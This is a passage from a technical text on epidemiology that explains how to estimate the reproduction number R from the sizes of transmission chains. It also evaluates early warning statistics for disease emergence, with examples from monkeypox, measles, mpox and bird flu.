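Because of the delay, a health agency can also misjudge how much vaccination it needs. In the earlier example of an infection with an R0 of 17, the effective number passes 1 when coverage drops below about 94%. If coverage falls by one percentage point a year and the first large outbreak comes at 91%, returning to the previous year's 92% would leave the effective number at 1.36. The threshold is still about 94%, and coverage fell below it about three years before the outbreak. An observer who didn't know this could mistake the delay for hysteresis, because restoring the conditions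 that held just before the outbreak does not end the danger.

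## What do the sizes of small outbreaks reveal about R?

A health agency can distinguish a rise in R from a rise in introductions by looking at the sizes of individual transmission chains, but not from the total number of cases alone. More introductions produce more chains without changing their average size, which increases only if R rises. If the agency can sort its cases into chains, it can therefore estimate R without knowing how often introductions occur.

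### From chain sizes to R

An introduction causes R further cases on average, those cause R², and so on. Below the threshold, the mean chain size is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

An observed mean is the number of cases divided by the number of chains, so turning the formula around gives

estimated R = 1 − (number of chains)/(number of cases).

Suppose 100 chains have ended, with 143 cases among them. The estimate of R is 1 − 100/143 = 0.30. Each chain starts with one introduced case, so 100 of the 143 people caught the infection elsewhere and the other 43 caught it from someone in their chain. The 143 people therefore caused 43 infections, an average of 0.30 each, which matches the estimate.

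Contact tracing, which finds out who infected whom, cannot improve on this number, because it shows which people caused the 43 infections but does not change how many there were. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith confirmed this with the monkeypox cases of 1980–1984, where chain sizes and contact tracing gave the same estimate of R, 0.30, and the same 95% interval. They conclude that a programme monitoring R gains more from observing more chains than from tracing a few in detail, provided it counts the cases in each chain accurately.

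The estimate is always below 1, because every chain contains at least one introduction. It stays below 1 even when the true R is higher, as long as the data include only chains that have ended. *Outbreak size distributions in epidemics with multiple stages* (Antal and Krapivsky, 2012) derives the distribution of chain sizes for a model in which infected people infect others and recover at constant rates. Its formula implies that at R = 1.25, the chains that end have the same size distribution as chains at R = 0.8, but one introduction in five starts a chain that never ends. An agency that analysed only finished chains would miss that R had passed 1, although the upper end of its confidence interval could exceed 1.

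### Why some chains grow much larger than others

The mean chain size depends only on R, but the variation in sizes also depends on how evenly people transmit. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith describe the number of people each case infects with a negative binomial distribution with mean R and variance R(1 + R/k), where k is the dispersion parameter. When k is small, most cases infect nobody and a few infect many. As k grows, the variance approaches R and the distribution approaches a Poisson distribution, which applies when everyone is equally infectious and the number each person infects varies only by chance.

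The probability that a chain has exactly j cases is

P(j) = [Γ(kj + j − 1)/(Γ(kj) Γ(j + 1))] × (R/k)^(j−1)/(1 + R/k)^(kj+j−1).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula requires that the j people in a chain cause exactly j − 1 infections in total, and that the chain not stop before it reaches j cases. In a chain of two, the two people must cause one infection in total. The first person must cause it, because otherwise there is no second person. Only one of the two possible arrangements therefore works, and in general 1/j of the arrangements do. *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore, March 2020* (Tariq, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives a version of the formula that also allows for several introductions in a cluster.

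With Poisson transmission, the formula simplifies to

P(j) = (jR)^(j−1) e^(−jR)/j!

The table shows what to expect from 1,000 chains at R = 0.30. The middle column, k = 1, corresponds to Antal and Krapivsky's model. The best estimate of k from the monkeypox chain sizes was 0.36.

| Cases in the chain | k = 0.36 | k = 1 | Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 804 | 769 | 741 |
| 2–4 | 166 | 207 | 241 |
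| 5–9 | 26 | 22 | 17 |
| 10 or more | 4.2 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

All three columns have the same mean, 1.43 cases. Uneven transmission produces more isolated cases and more large chains, but fewer medium-sized ones. This pattern allows k to be estimated from chain sizes alone, though not very precisely. For monkeypox, chain sizes gave a 95% interval for k of 0.14 to 2.57, compared with 0.17 to 0.75 from contact tracing. Contact tracing therefore improves the estimate of k, although it adds nothing to the estimate of R.

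### The long tail near the threshold

Large chains become common only when R is close to 1. Stirling's approximation for factorials, j! ≈ √(2πj) j^j e^(−j), turns the Poisson formula into

P(j) ≈ j^(−3/2) e^(−j/ξ)/(R√(2π)), with 1/ξ = R − 1 − ln R.

At R = 1 the exponential factor equals 1, and the probability of a chain of j cases falls as j^(−3/2). The share of chains with at least x cases then falls as x^(−1/2), so multiplying x by 100 reduces the share only tenfold. Below the threshold, the exponential factor cuts off the tail at sizes of around ξ. Near R = 1, ξ is about 2/(1 − R)², which gives 50 cases at R = 0.8 and 200 at R = 0.9. The exact values are 43 and 187.

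With Poisson transmission, about one introduction in 700 leads to a chain of 100 or more cases at R = 0.8, one in 57 at R = 0.9 and one in 13 at R = 1. At R = 0.5, almost none do. As R rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the mean chain size doubles, while chains of 100 or more cases become about 12 times as common.

Antal and Krapivsky prove that the exponent is −3/2 at the threshold for any infection with a single type of case, as long as the number of people each case infects has a finite variance. The value of k therefore affects the cutoff but not the exponent. Near the threshold, the cutoff is about 2(1 + 1/k)/(1 − R)², which is nearly four times as large at k = 0.36 as with Poisson transmission. So a long tail can result from superspreading as well as from an R close to 1.

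In theory, the mean chain size is infinite at R = 1, but in a real population it stays finite because a large outbreak uses up the people it could infect. Once M people in a population of N have caught the infection, R has fallen from 1 to about 1 − M/N, which gives a mean chain size of N/M. Antal and Krapivsky set this equal to √M, which is roughly the mean at the threshold if chains stop at M cases. The largest outbreaks then grow in proportion to N^(2/3) and the mean size in proportion to N^(1/3). At the threshold, a population a thousand times larger would have largest outbreaks about a hundred times as large and a mean size about ten times as large.

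### How many chains are enough?

The approximate standard error of the estimate from n chains is

√(R(1 + R/k)(1 − R)/n).

The standard error of the estimate of R follows from the variance of chain sizes, which is R(1 + R/k)/(1 − R)³. With 20 chains and an R of 0.5, the standard error is 0.11 if transmission is Poisson and 0.17 if k is 0.36. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so with k = 0.36 it would run from roughly 0.16 to 0.84. Halving the interval's width would take 80 chains.

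For a fixed number of chains, the standard error of the estimate of R eventually shrinks as R approaches 1, because the chains contain more cases, but the distance to the threshold shrinks faster. With 20 chains and Poisson transmission, the standard error is 22% of that distance at R = 0.5 and 67% at R = 0.9. With more variable transmission (k = 0.36), it is larger than the whole distance at R = 0.9.

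Detecting a change in R takes more data than roughly estimating R. Polyakov and Breban (2016), in *Bayesian Monitoring of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, simulated Poisson outbreaks in which R jumped from 0.6 to 0.85 halfway through. Two values of R will usually fit a series slightly better than one, so they accepted a change only when the two-value fit was clearly better. On average, this took about 100 outbreaks. By the standard-error formula, the same precision at k = 0.36 would take nearly three times as many.

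Assuming the wrong k makes the results look more certain than they are. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith simulated new sets of chains with the same R as in the 1980s monkeypox data, then tested for a change in R at the 5% level. With 100 new chains, the test wrongly detected a change 5.0% of the time when they estimated k from the data, 10.8% when they fixed k at 1, and 15.5% when they assumed Poisson transmission. Using 500 chains barely changed the error rates under the two wrong assumptions, because the assumed uncertainty was still too small.

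### When is a single chain suspiciously large?

A health agency may not have time to collect a hundred chains. It can instead calculate how large a chain could become by chance at the usual R, and investigate any that grow larger. If the agency checks each chain as it is reported, it might set the cutoff at a size that only one chain in a thousand should reach. With the monkeypox estimates, a cutoff that assumes Poisson transmission would flag 0.43% of chains even if nothing had changed. Using the correct k would reduce this to 0.09%.

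The cutoff has to be higher for the largest chain in a batch, because more chains mean more chances of a large one. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith calculate that the largest of 100 monkeypox chains would have fewer than 17 cases with 95% probability and fewer than 31 with 99.9% probability. They suggest investigating a chain of 17 and treating one of 31 as almost certain evidence that R has risen. If transmission were Poisson, the cutoffs would be 10 and 16. At k = 0.36, however, about a third of batches of 100 contain a chain of 10 or more, so a cutoff of 10 would often cause a false alarm.

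This method can miss a moderate rise. If R went from 0.30 to 0.5 with k still at 0.36, the largest of 100 chains would reach 17 cases only about 60% of the time. A very large chain is also a poor basis for estimating the new R. *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States* argues that an outbreak chosen for its size, such as the one that began at Disneyland in California, will almost inevitably give too high an estimate. The study instead followed later transmission from people exposed at the park, treating them as if they had been seeded across the state. These chains were not selected for their size, although the exposed people's contacts may still have differed from the general population.

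### Measles in Britain after vaccination fell

*Measles Outbreaks in a Population with Declining Vaccine Uptake* (Jansen, Stollenwerk and colleagues, 2003) is the best-known use of chain sizes as a warning. In England and Wales, uptake of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had reached 91% by 1998, then declined amid claims of serious side effects, which other research has refuted. Jansen and colleagues compared outbreaks in 1995–1998 with those in 1999–2002, excluding any that parents had caused by deliberately bringing susceptible and infected children together.

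They also excluded isolated cases, which surveillance tends to misrepresent. Excluding them raises the mean outbreak size, so the usual formula would overestimate R. In their model, the mean size of the remaining outbreaks is m = 2/(1 − R), so R = 1 − 2/m. The estimate of R rose from 0.47 (90% interval 0.36 to 0.55) to 0.82 (0.71 to 0.87). By these figures, measles was still below the threshold but had moved much closer to it.

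Polyakov and Breban later tested whether the change was visible without any information on vaccination by trying every division of the 78 outbreaks into an earlier and a later group. The best division came after the 35th outbreak, the last of 1998, which was where Jansen and colleagues had divided the data because of the vaccine controversy. This agreement is good evidence that the rise did not depend on a convenient choice of dates. But the method also used the outbreaks of the next four years, so the result does not show that it would have given a warning in 1998.

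Their estimates were higher, at 0.54 and 0.86, mainly because they assumed Poisson transmission, whereas Jansen and colleagues used a model equivalent to k = 1. When isolated cases are excluded from the data, the estimate of R depends on k. If k were 0.36, the same mean outbreak sizes would give estimates of about 0.39 and 0.77. R rises by a similar amount under all three assumptions, but its final distance from the threshold ranges from 0.14 to 0.23.

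Jansen and colleagues also cited the shape of the distribution as evidence. In the later period, the share of outbreaks of at least a given size declined roughly as x^(−1/2), as expected at R = 1. The shape is less informative than the estimate of R, because the cutoff in their model is already about 100 cases at R = 0.82, and the later period had only 43 outbreaks. Clusters of unvaccinated people can also lengthen the tail. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith note that large measles outbreaks in developed countries often occur in communities where many people refuse vaccination. Transmission in such a community can differ greatly from the national average, and their model does not include this difference.

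### Missed cases, merged chains and unfinished outbreaks

All these estimates require a correct count of both chains and cases. Missed cases can bias the estimate of R in either direction, depending on how health workers find the others. For example, 80 isolated cases and 32 chains of four make 112 chains and 208 cases. With complete data, the estimate of R is 1 − 112/208 = 0.46. If routine surveillance finds each case with a probability of one half, it will on average detect 40 of the isolated cases and at least one case in 30 of the larger chains. The count is then 70 chains and 104 cases, and the estimate falls to 1 − 70/104 = 0.33.

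If health workers then investigate the known chains and find all their cases, the count rises to 160 cases, still in 70 chains. The estimate of R is now 0.56, which is too high because the data still omit half of the isolated cases but hardly any of the larger chains.

Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith simulated both kinds of detection and found that estimates of R and k were fairly reliable if surveillance observed at least 80% of cases. They think the well-funded monkeypox programme of the 1980s probably met this standard, but many other programmes could not. Because isolated cases are the easiest to miss, missed cases usually make transmission look more even than it is, so Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith argue that the low k for monkeypox is unlikely to be an artefact. Missed cases also affect the variance and autocorrelation of case counts, which a later section covers.

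Counting several transmission chains as one biases the estimate of R upwards. The monkeypox data contained 209 cases in 125 clusters, but investigators had found that some clusters included several people infected by animals. Counting each of those infections as a separate introduction gives 147 introductions and an R of 0.30, whereas treating each cluster as a single chain would have given 0.40. Working out which later case belonged to which introduction is less important, because the estimate of R depends only on the total numbers of cases and introductions. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith divided the mixed clusters in two ways, one as evenly as possible and the other with as many isolated cases as possible, and found that the estimate of R was identical and only k changed noticeably.

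When an outbreak is analysed in real time, some chains are still growing. Tariq and colleagues studied Singapore on 17 March 2020, when it had 18 COVID-19 clusters of 2 to 48 cases. They calculated how much of each person's infectious period had been observed and adjusted the probabilities of the cluster sizes to match. They estimated R at 0.6, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.02, so the data did not quite rule out an R above 1. They left out local cases with no known link to a cluster, which probably lowered the estimate, because those people must have caught the infection from someone in Singapore.

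Genetic sequencing is another way to define the groups. *Estimating the reproduction number and transmission heterogeneity from the size distribution* (2024) uses clusters of cases whose pathogens have identical genomes. If p is the probability that a person passes on the infection without a detectable mutation, each case adds an average of pR cases to its own cluster. The clusters can therefore stay small even when R is above 1. Simulations showed that the method works up to R = 1/p, the threshold above which a cluster can keep growing. The method requires good estimates of p and of the share of infections sequenced.

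### Recent estimates for mpox and bird flu

Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, has become a test of whether chain sizes can reveal a long-term rise in R. In *Updating Reproduction Number Estimates for Mpox in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, Charniga, McCollum and colleagues (2024) studied confirmed cases in the province of Tshuapa from 2013 to 2017 and estimated R at 0.82, more than twice the 1980s figure. The table shows that the simple count of clusters and cases gives a much lower value. It also includes recent estimates for two strains of bird flu.

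| Data | Chains or clusters | Cases | 1 − chains/cases | Published R (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeypox, DR Congo, 1980–1984 | 147 | 209 | 0.30 | 0.30 (0.21–0.42) |
| Mpox, Tshuapa, 2013–2017 | 334 | 934 | 0.64 | 0.82 (0.79–0.85) |
| H5N1, United States, to August 2025 | 70 | 73 | 0.04 | 0.046 (0.020–0.090) |
| H7N7, Netherlands, 2003 | 86 | 89 | 0.03 | 0.045 (0.014–0.126) |

The gap between 0.64 and 0.82 comes from a correction for missed cases. A household study in one part of Tshuapa had found that 41% of cases were reported, and only 60% of confirmed cases had both a date and a location. Charniga and colleagues therefore assumed that their data contained 25% of all infections. They lacked complete contact tracing, so they grouped cases that occurred within 0.7 kilometres and 233 days of each other. The 233-day limit is long enough to allow for several unreported cases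 between two reported ones.

These choices affect the estimate of R more than its narrow confidence interval suggests. Different combinations of reporting rates and grouping limits gave values from 0.67 to 0.92, and a distance limit of 10 kilometres gave 0.89. Charniga and colleagues also assumed one introduction per cluster, but nearly half of the patients with available data had touched a wild animal in the weeks before they fell ill, and the proportion was similar for isolated cases and larger clusters. The estimate is too low if some apparently isolated cases belonged to larger, unreported chains. It is too high if some clusters contained several infections from animals, although a separate analysis that allowed for this lowered it only slightly.

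A cruder comparison, which treats every cluster as one chain and ignores missed cases, also suggests that R rose, from 0.40 in the 1980s to 0.64 in Tshuapa. This comparison is also inexact, because the two programmes defined clusters differently. But the loss of immunity since smallpox vaccination ended could plausibly explain a rise.

*Role of community and sexual contacts as drivers of MPXV clade I* (2026) projects this loss of immunity forwards for clade Ia, one of the virus's genetic groups. In the projection, R rises from 0.82 in 2015 to 0.90 in 2024, and the mean chain grows from 5.6 cases to 10. The projection takes 0.82 as its starting point, so it does not independently confirm that figure, though the study reports that the 2024 value fits its own estimates from case counts. *Epidemiologic Quantities for Monkeypox Virus Clade I from Historical Data* (Marziano, Guzzetta and colleagues,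 2024) also puts R for the country below 1 in the first half of 2024.

In the Kivu provinces, by contrast, sexual contact adds to the transmission of clade Ib. The 2026 study projects an overall R of about 1.5 there, if clade Ib spreads through other community contact in the same way as clade Ia. Chain sizes from one region cannot warn of a new route of transmission pushing R above 1 elsewhere. *Dynamics of global mpox epidemics, 1970–2025* (2026), a review, also finds that estimates from different studies vary far more than chance would explain, so comparing any two of them is risky.

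The bird flu estimates are much further from the threshold. In *Estimates of epidemiological parameters for H5N1 influenza in humans*, Ward, Lambert and colleagues (2025) counted 70 human cases in the United States up to August 2025, 67 of them in people who had known contact with infected animals. The other three had no identified source, so Ward and colleagues assumed that each had caught the virus from an undetected human case. Adding these three assumed cases gives 73 cases in 70 chains and a median estimate for R of 0.046. Including a probable household infection as well raised the estimate only to 0.050.

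Even these low values depend on the assumption that the three people caught the virus from other people. If animals infected them instead, the first version contains no human transmission. If they were at the end of longer undetected chains, R is higher. There are too few secondary cases to estimate superspreading with any precision, and the 95% interval for k runs from 0.02 to 2.8. *A Rapid Review Contrasting the Evidence on Avian Influenza A(H5Nx)* (2025) found no confirmed transmission between people for either of the two virus groups it examined, but expressed doubt that surveillance would have detected it.

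A low R estimated from confirmed cases is weak reassurance if most infections are too mild for anyone to report. In the Dutch H7N7 outbreak of 2003, the confirmed cases included only three household infections, which is why the estimate of R is so low. But a study found antibodies to H7 viruses in 33 of 56 household contacts of infected poultry workers. Ward and colleagues accept that the true R may have been higher, and suggest that people with infected eyes could have passed on the virus through shared towels.

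## How is a rising statistic turned into an alarm, and how often is it false?

Investigators can estimate R from chain sizes only if they can sort cases into chains. An agency that has only weekly counts must look for a trend in a statistic such as the variance. The usual procedure is to remove any slow trend from the counts, compute the statistic in a moving window, measure how consistently it rises and sound an alarm if the result passes a threshold. The choices made in these steps affect how often the alarm is false.

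### One series, from counts to alarm

Suppose an analyst has six years of weekly counts from one region, 312 in all. The analyst smooths the counts to estimate their slow trend, then subtracts that trend from the counts. The first reading is the variance of what remains in weeks 1–100, the second is the variance in weeks 2–101, and so on, for a total of 213 readings.

The most common measure of whether such readings are rising is Kendall's τ, which compares every reading with every later one. It equals the number of pairs that rise minus the number that fall, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for a series that always falls to 1 for one that always rises. For the readings 4, 6, 5, 9 and 12, nine of the ten pairs rise and one falls (6 to 5), so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, these readings would trigger an alarm.

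Kendall's τ ignores the size of a rise, so 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 scores the same as 4, 40, 400. It also depends on the period chosen. Southall and colleagues warn that a statistic that climbs quickly and then slips a little can score zero or less. For example, variance readings of 4, 12, 11, 10, 9 have a τ of −0.2, although the variance has more than doubled. Researchers who study a past epidemic can end the period at the estimated crossing, but an agency working in real time doesn't know when the crossing will happen.

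Some researchers instead set a threshold on the statistic itself, such as two standard deviations of its past values. Brett and Rohani's detector, covered in a later section, combines several statistics into one score.

### Removing the trend without removing the signal

Counts that climb smoothly from 0 to 10, with no fluctuations, have a variance of about 8 and an autocorrelation close to 1. Analysts therefore try to remove the trend first. In Gaussian detrending, they subtract a weighted average of the surrounding weeks, with weights that follow a bell curve. If the curve is too narrow, the average follows the fluctuations and subtracting it removes them too, while a curve that is too wide leaves part of the trend in the data.

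*The problem of detrending when analysing potential indicators of disease elimination* (Gama Dessavre, Southall and colleagues, 2019) showed that detrending can make a warning signal fall when it should rise. In its simulations of an infection in 20,000 people, R0 fell slowly from 5 to 0. The variance across many simulations rose before the threshold, as theory predicted. But when the moving average was subtracted from a single simulation, the variance declined. Subtracting the average of just four simulations instead restored the rise, so the decline came from subtracting the moving average and not from the moving window used to calculate the variance.

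A real region has only one history to analyse, but it may have similar neighbours to compare it with. Gama Dessavre and colleagues therefore divided their population into four or nine linked districts and subtracted the average across districts from each district's data. This method, called spatial detrending, doesn't require choosing a smoothing width, and its results were closer to theory, especially with nine districts. It assumes that the districts are alike, and it generally became less accurate when more people moved between them.

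Closer agreement with theory did not always make the statistic a better classifier. In the single population, the moving-average method better distinguished an eliminated infection from one that had stalled above the threshold, even though its variance moved in the wrong direction. The method produced smoother curves, which were easier to separate.

Seasons also add a regular trend. *Forecasting infectious disease emergence subject to seasonal forcing* simulated an infection in 200,000 people, with an average R0 that stayed at 0.56 and then climbed to 1 over five years. Seasonal swings in transmission ranged from zero to as large as its starting level. The study tried to remove the seasonal trend by subtracting either an estimated seasonal pattern or the count from the same week a year earlier. Neither method consistently improved the signals, and autocorrelation and the index of dispersion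 either did not improve or got worse. Below the threshold, most cases came in scattered small outbreaks, not in a yearly cycle, so subtracting last year's counts creates a false dip one year after each outbreak.

By contrast, *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* (2023), a review, calls detrending essential for seasonal data and recommends several years of records. The simulations don't show whether detrending is needed, because their seasonal swings were equally strong whether or not R0 was rising, and so could not by themselves cause a false difference between the two cases. In a real record, seasonal peaks could grow for reasons unrelated to R, which would also raise the variance.

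### How long should the window be?

A short window contains too little information. At R0 = 0.9, with infections that last a week on average, 100 weekly readings of prevalence estimate the mean only about as well as five independent readings would. A long window mixes data from different values of R0. Brett and colleagues raised R0 from 0 to 2 over ten years, so it changed by 0.38 within a 100-week window and would change by about 1.15 within a 300-week one.

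Brett and colleagues judged 100 weeks long enough for most statistics, but a single reading still leaves R0 uncertain. In a simulated population of 1,000 with a 52-week window, a variance of 40 was consistent with any R0 from about 0.8 to 1.1, so they recommend following a sequence of readings.

### Scoring a signal

Researchers test a signal on simulations that approach the epidemic threshold and on null simulations that do not. Sensitivity is the share of approaching simulations that trigger the alarm, and specificity is the share of null simulations that do not trigger it. Raising the signal value that triggers the alarm lowers sensitivity and raises specificity.

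The AUC summarises performance over all thresholds. Suppose three approaching series have τ values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and three null series have 0.6, 0 and −0.4. The approaching series has the higher τ in seven of the nine pairings, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. A threshold of 0.4 would catch two approaching series with one false alarm, while 0.7 would catch one with no false alarms.

An AUC below 0.5 means the statistic tends to fall as the threshold approaches. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025) therefore reports the distance from 0.5 in either direction. This distance measures how well the statistic separates the two sets, but an agency would have to know in advance whether to look for a rise or a fall.

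In the simulations without seasonality, the mean and the variance-based statistics had AUCs above 0.85. The strongest seasonality lowered the AUC by 0.05 for the mean and 0.07 for the variance.

### The null model decides the verdict

Those scores come from a comparison with earlier years of the same simulations, when average transmission was constant. The good performance of the mean suggests that this was an easy test. The mean would also rise if introductions became more frequent, but the null model did not include an increase in introductions.

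Southall and colleagues report that signals that easily distinguish an approaching threshold from a constant R can perform poorly when the null series is also changing. Gama Dessavre and colleagues ran this harder kind of test, using null series in which R0 fell as it did in the others but stopped at 1.3, above the threshold of 1. Kendall's τ for the variance then separated the two sets hardly better than chance. τ for the coefficient of variation separated them almost perfectly, but that result applies to elimination, not emergence, because the coefficient of variation stays flat before emergence.

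An equivalent test for emergence would include infections whose R rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and stays there. In the birth-death-immigration process, this rise would increase the variance of prevalence about sixfold. An alarm would count as false because R never crosses 1, although it would correctly indicate that R had moved closer to 1. A change in reporting can also produce a trend, even when R stays the same.

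### The dispute over p-values

An agency might ask how often a τ as high as its own would occur by chance. The standard test for Kendall's τ assumes independent readings, and with 213 of them any value above about 0.09 would count as significant. But neighbouring 100-week windows share 99 weeks, and six years contain only three windows that do not overlap. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) point out in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* that with enough data this test finds a significant trend whether or not there is a warning signal. In one simulation of a stable population, they found a τ of 0.7 for autocorrelation.

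Many researchers use a bootstrap instead. They generate artificial series without an approaching threshold, and the p-value is the share of these series whose τ is at least as high as that of the real data. It is better to simulate the series from an autoregressive model fitted to the data, in which each value depends partly on the previous one, than to shuffle the original data. Shuffling destroys the autocorrelation that makes even a stable series drift.

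Southall and colleagues also cite White and collaborators, who say that researchers should not use p-values to interpret simulation models. A common argument for this view is that researchers can make almost any difference between two sets of simulations significant by running more of them. That argument is weaker against a bootstrapped p-value, because extra simulations only make its estimate more precise. The p-value still depends on the null model, however, and an autoregressive model with constant parameters is again an easy null model.

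Repeated testing causes further false alarms. If an agency recalculates the p-value every month and acts the first time it falls below 0.05, more than 5% of stable series will eventually trigger an alarm. A study of malaria in Kericho, Kenya, recalculated p-values this way as data accumulated. Southall and colleagues note that the study's method has not been tested on series without a transition, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

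### Comparing two explanations directly

Boettiger and Hastings proposed fitting two models to the data, one stable and one approaching a threshold, and comparing the fits. Their statistic, Cox's δ, is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. Each likelihood is the probability of the observed data under that model, calculated with the settings that make this probability highest.

Brett and colleagues adapted the test to infections using the birth-death-immigration process. The null hypothesis is that R0 is constant, and the alternative is that it changes linearly from some starting value. Since the alternative includes a slope of zero, it always fits at least as well as the null, so δ cannot be negative.

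In the worked example, R0 rose from 0 to 1.2 over 12 years and crossed 1 after ten. The fit used only the first 312 weeks, when R0 was still at or below 0.6. The fitted line rose by 0.00183 a week, compared with a true rate of 0.00192, and reached 1 after 10.5 years. δ was 10.78, meaning the data were about 220 times as probable under the best rising model as under the best constant one.

Brett and colleagues tested the method under idealized conditions, giving it the true rates of introduction and recovery, exact weekly prevalence and an R0 that really did rise in a straight line. The predicted date also depends on the rise continuing unchanged for four more years. Across repeated simulations, the average prediction was generally close to the true date, but the 95% intervals were wide.

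They counted δ above 2 as evidence of emergence, a rule taken from the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model for each extra parameter. Under standard theory, if R is constant and there is plenty of data, δ would exceed 2 by chance about 16% of the time, or 8% if the fit allows only rising trends. Boettiger and Hastings had warned against such rules because they don't give the rates of false and missed alarms, and had estimated those rates by simulating 500 series from each fitted model and calculating δ for each series. The table compares δ with Kendall's τ for variance on three data sets.

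| Data set | Crashes detected at 5% false alarms: variance | Same, δ | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | Same, δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice-core record of a glaciation | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

The models behind these figures approach a fold, not an epidemic threshold. Variance did little better than chance on two of the three, even though the test series match the assumptions of δ exactly.

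Cox's δ works best when R rises quickly, because a constant R then fits the data badly. An R0 that rises from 0 to 2 over 20 years changes by 0.38 in 200 weeks, or by 0.19 if the rise takes 40 years. In Brett and colleagues' simulations, when the rise took 20 years or less and the window was at least 200 weeks, more than 75% of the time δ exceeded 2 before R0 crossed the epidemic threshold. Moving-window statistics did better with slow emergence, when R0 was nearly constant within each window.

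### Classifiers trained on simulated epidemics

A neural network can learn which patterns precede a threshold without anyone choosing a statistic. Chakraborty, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained one on 100,000 simulated series in *An early warning indicator trained on stochastic disease-spreading models with different noises*. In many of the null series, transmission also rose but never reached the threshold, which makes the test harder than if R were constant. Miry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) added simulations of randomly generated systems to the training data in *Deep Learning for Disease Outbreak Prediction*.

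| Classifier | Test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues, 500 time points | Simulated epidemics | about 1 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, 500 time points | COVID-19 in Edmonton, Canada | below 0.5 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, 100 time points | COVID-19 in Edmonton, Canada | 0.71 |
| Miry and colleagues | Simulated epidemics with a latent period | about 0.99 |
| Miry and colleagues | Influenza in the United Kingdom | 0.73 |
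| Miry and colleagues | COVID-19 in Edmonton, Canada | 0.43 |

The Edmonton data are too few to show much. Chakraborty and colleagues had seven series that ended when estimated R reached 1, and their null series were the same seven with the last four weeks removed. With seven series in each group, a useless classifier's AUC would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.16, so neither 0.71 nor 0.43 is clearly different from chance. The 100-point classifier flagged every approaching series and about half of the null ones. But R was about to reach 1 in the null series too, so some of these "false alarms" could count as correct warnings four weeks ahead.

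The near-perfect scores on simulations show that the networks can recognise data similar to what they were trained on. When Miry and colleagues trained a network only on noisy epidemic models, its accuracy was above 99% on new series from those models but 56% on the randomly generated systems, where guessing would give 50%. The epidemic training models also contain no introductions and treat the number infected as continuous, so they leave out the short transmission chains and whole-number counts of a real subcritical infection.

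*Koopman Representations for Early Outbreak Warning and Minimal Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.9999, but for forecasting rather than early warning. Its classifier uses five days of simulated data, ending between day 4 and day 12, to predict whether an outbreak will become large.

### When most alarms are false

Even a fairly good signal produces mostly false alarms if few systems are approaching a threshold. Suppose an agency monitors 1,000 combinations of disease and region, and in ten of them R is approaching 1. With a sensitivity of 80%, the signal detects eight of the ten. If 20% of the other 990 trigger an alarm, there are 198 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 26 is correct.

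A higher threshold may not help much. Boettiger and Hastings found that variance in their simulated population had a 25% detection rate with a 5% false alarm rate. At those rates, the agency would get two or three true alarms and about 50 false ones. Requiring two statistics to rise together would help only if they tended to give false alarms in different places. Variance and autocorrelation from the same counts often rise together by chance, because a single long outbreak raises both.

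Whether 198 false alarms are acceptable depends on how health agencies respond. The 206 alarms include eight of the ten real cases, so they could be a useful list for checking vaccination records or testing blood samples for immunity, but they would be a poor basis for 206 emergency vaccination campaigns. Southall and colleagues consider high sensitivity critical for detecting disease emergence, because a missed warning can mean an epidemic.

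### Choosing only the records that ended badly

Tests on historical records can also make a signal look better than it is. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept all conditions constant, so no threshold was approaching, but 266 of the simulated populations collapsed by chance. Before collapsing, these populations were more likely to show rising variance and autocorrelation than the simulations as a whole.

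A population that collapses by chance must first suffer a run of random losses. That run makes successive values more alike and moves them far from the mean, so autocorrelation and variance both rise just before the collapse. A researcher who studied only the collapsed populations might conclude that the signals had worked. Fitting models directly gave no false sign of an approaching threshold in any of the 266 cases, though Boettiger and Hastings do not claim that this method always avoids the bias.

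The same bias can affect studies of epidemics. An infection with a constant R of 0.8 occasionally causes a large outbreak by chance. If researchers choose records for their large outbreaks, the first cases of those outbreaks can raise the variance and autocorrelation just before the supposed transition. Boettiger and Hastings recommend experiments with replicates, which include the populations that did not collapse. The nearest equivalent for surveillance data is to apply the same test to every region that kept records, including those where no epidemic followed.

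## What happens to the signals when cases are missed or lumped together?

The earlier formulas for variance and autocorrelation describe prevalence, but health agencies publish weekly or monthly case reports, which give incidence and omit undiagnosed cases. Missed cases distort estimates based on chain sizes, as described above. They also weaken most warning signals calculated from a series of case counts, but a constant rate of under-reporting does much less harm than a changing one.

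### From people infected to cases reported

Brett and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper on imperfect data that even complete case reports are not enough to reconstruct prevalence, because the time from infection to symptoms varies from person to person.

O'Dea and Drake worked out how case reports behave in the birth-death-immigration process. They assume a case enters the count when the person stops transmitting, for example because a doctor has diagnosed and isolated them. With one introduction a week and infections that last a week on average, the one-week autocorrelation at R0 = 0.5 is 0.61 for the number infected but only 0.33 for weekly case reports, even if no cases are missed. At R0 = 0.9, the values are 0.90 and 0.84.

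Now suppose that the agency records each case with probability ρ, independently of the others. Let M and V be the mean and variance of the true weekly number of cases. The mean number of reports is ρM. Their variance has two parts: ρ²V comes from the rise and fall of true cases, and ρ(1 − ρ)M comes from chance in which cases the agency finds. Dividing the total by ρM gives

index of dispersion of reports = 1 + ρ(V/M − 1).

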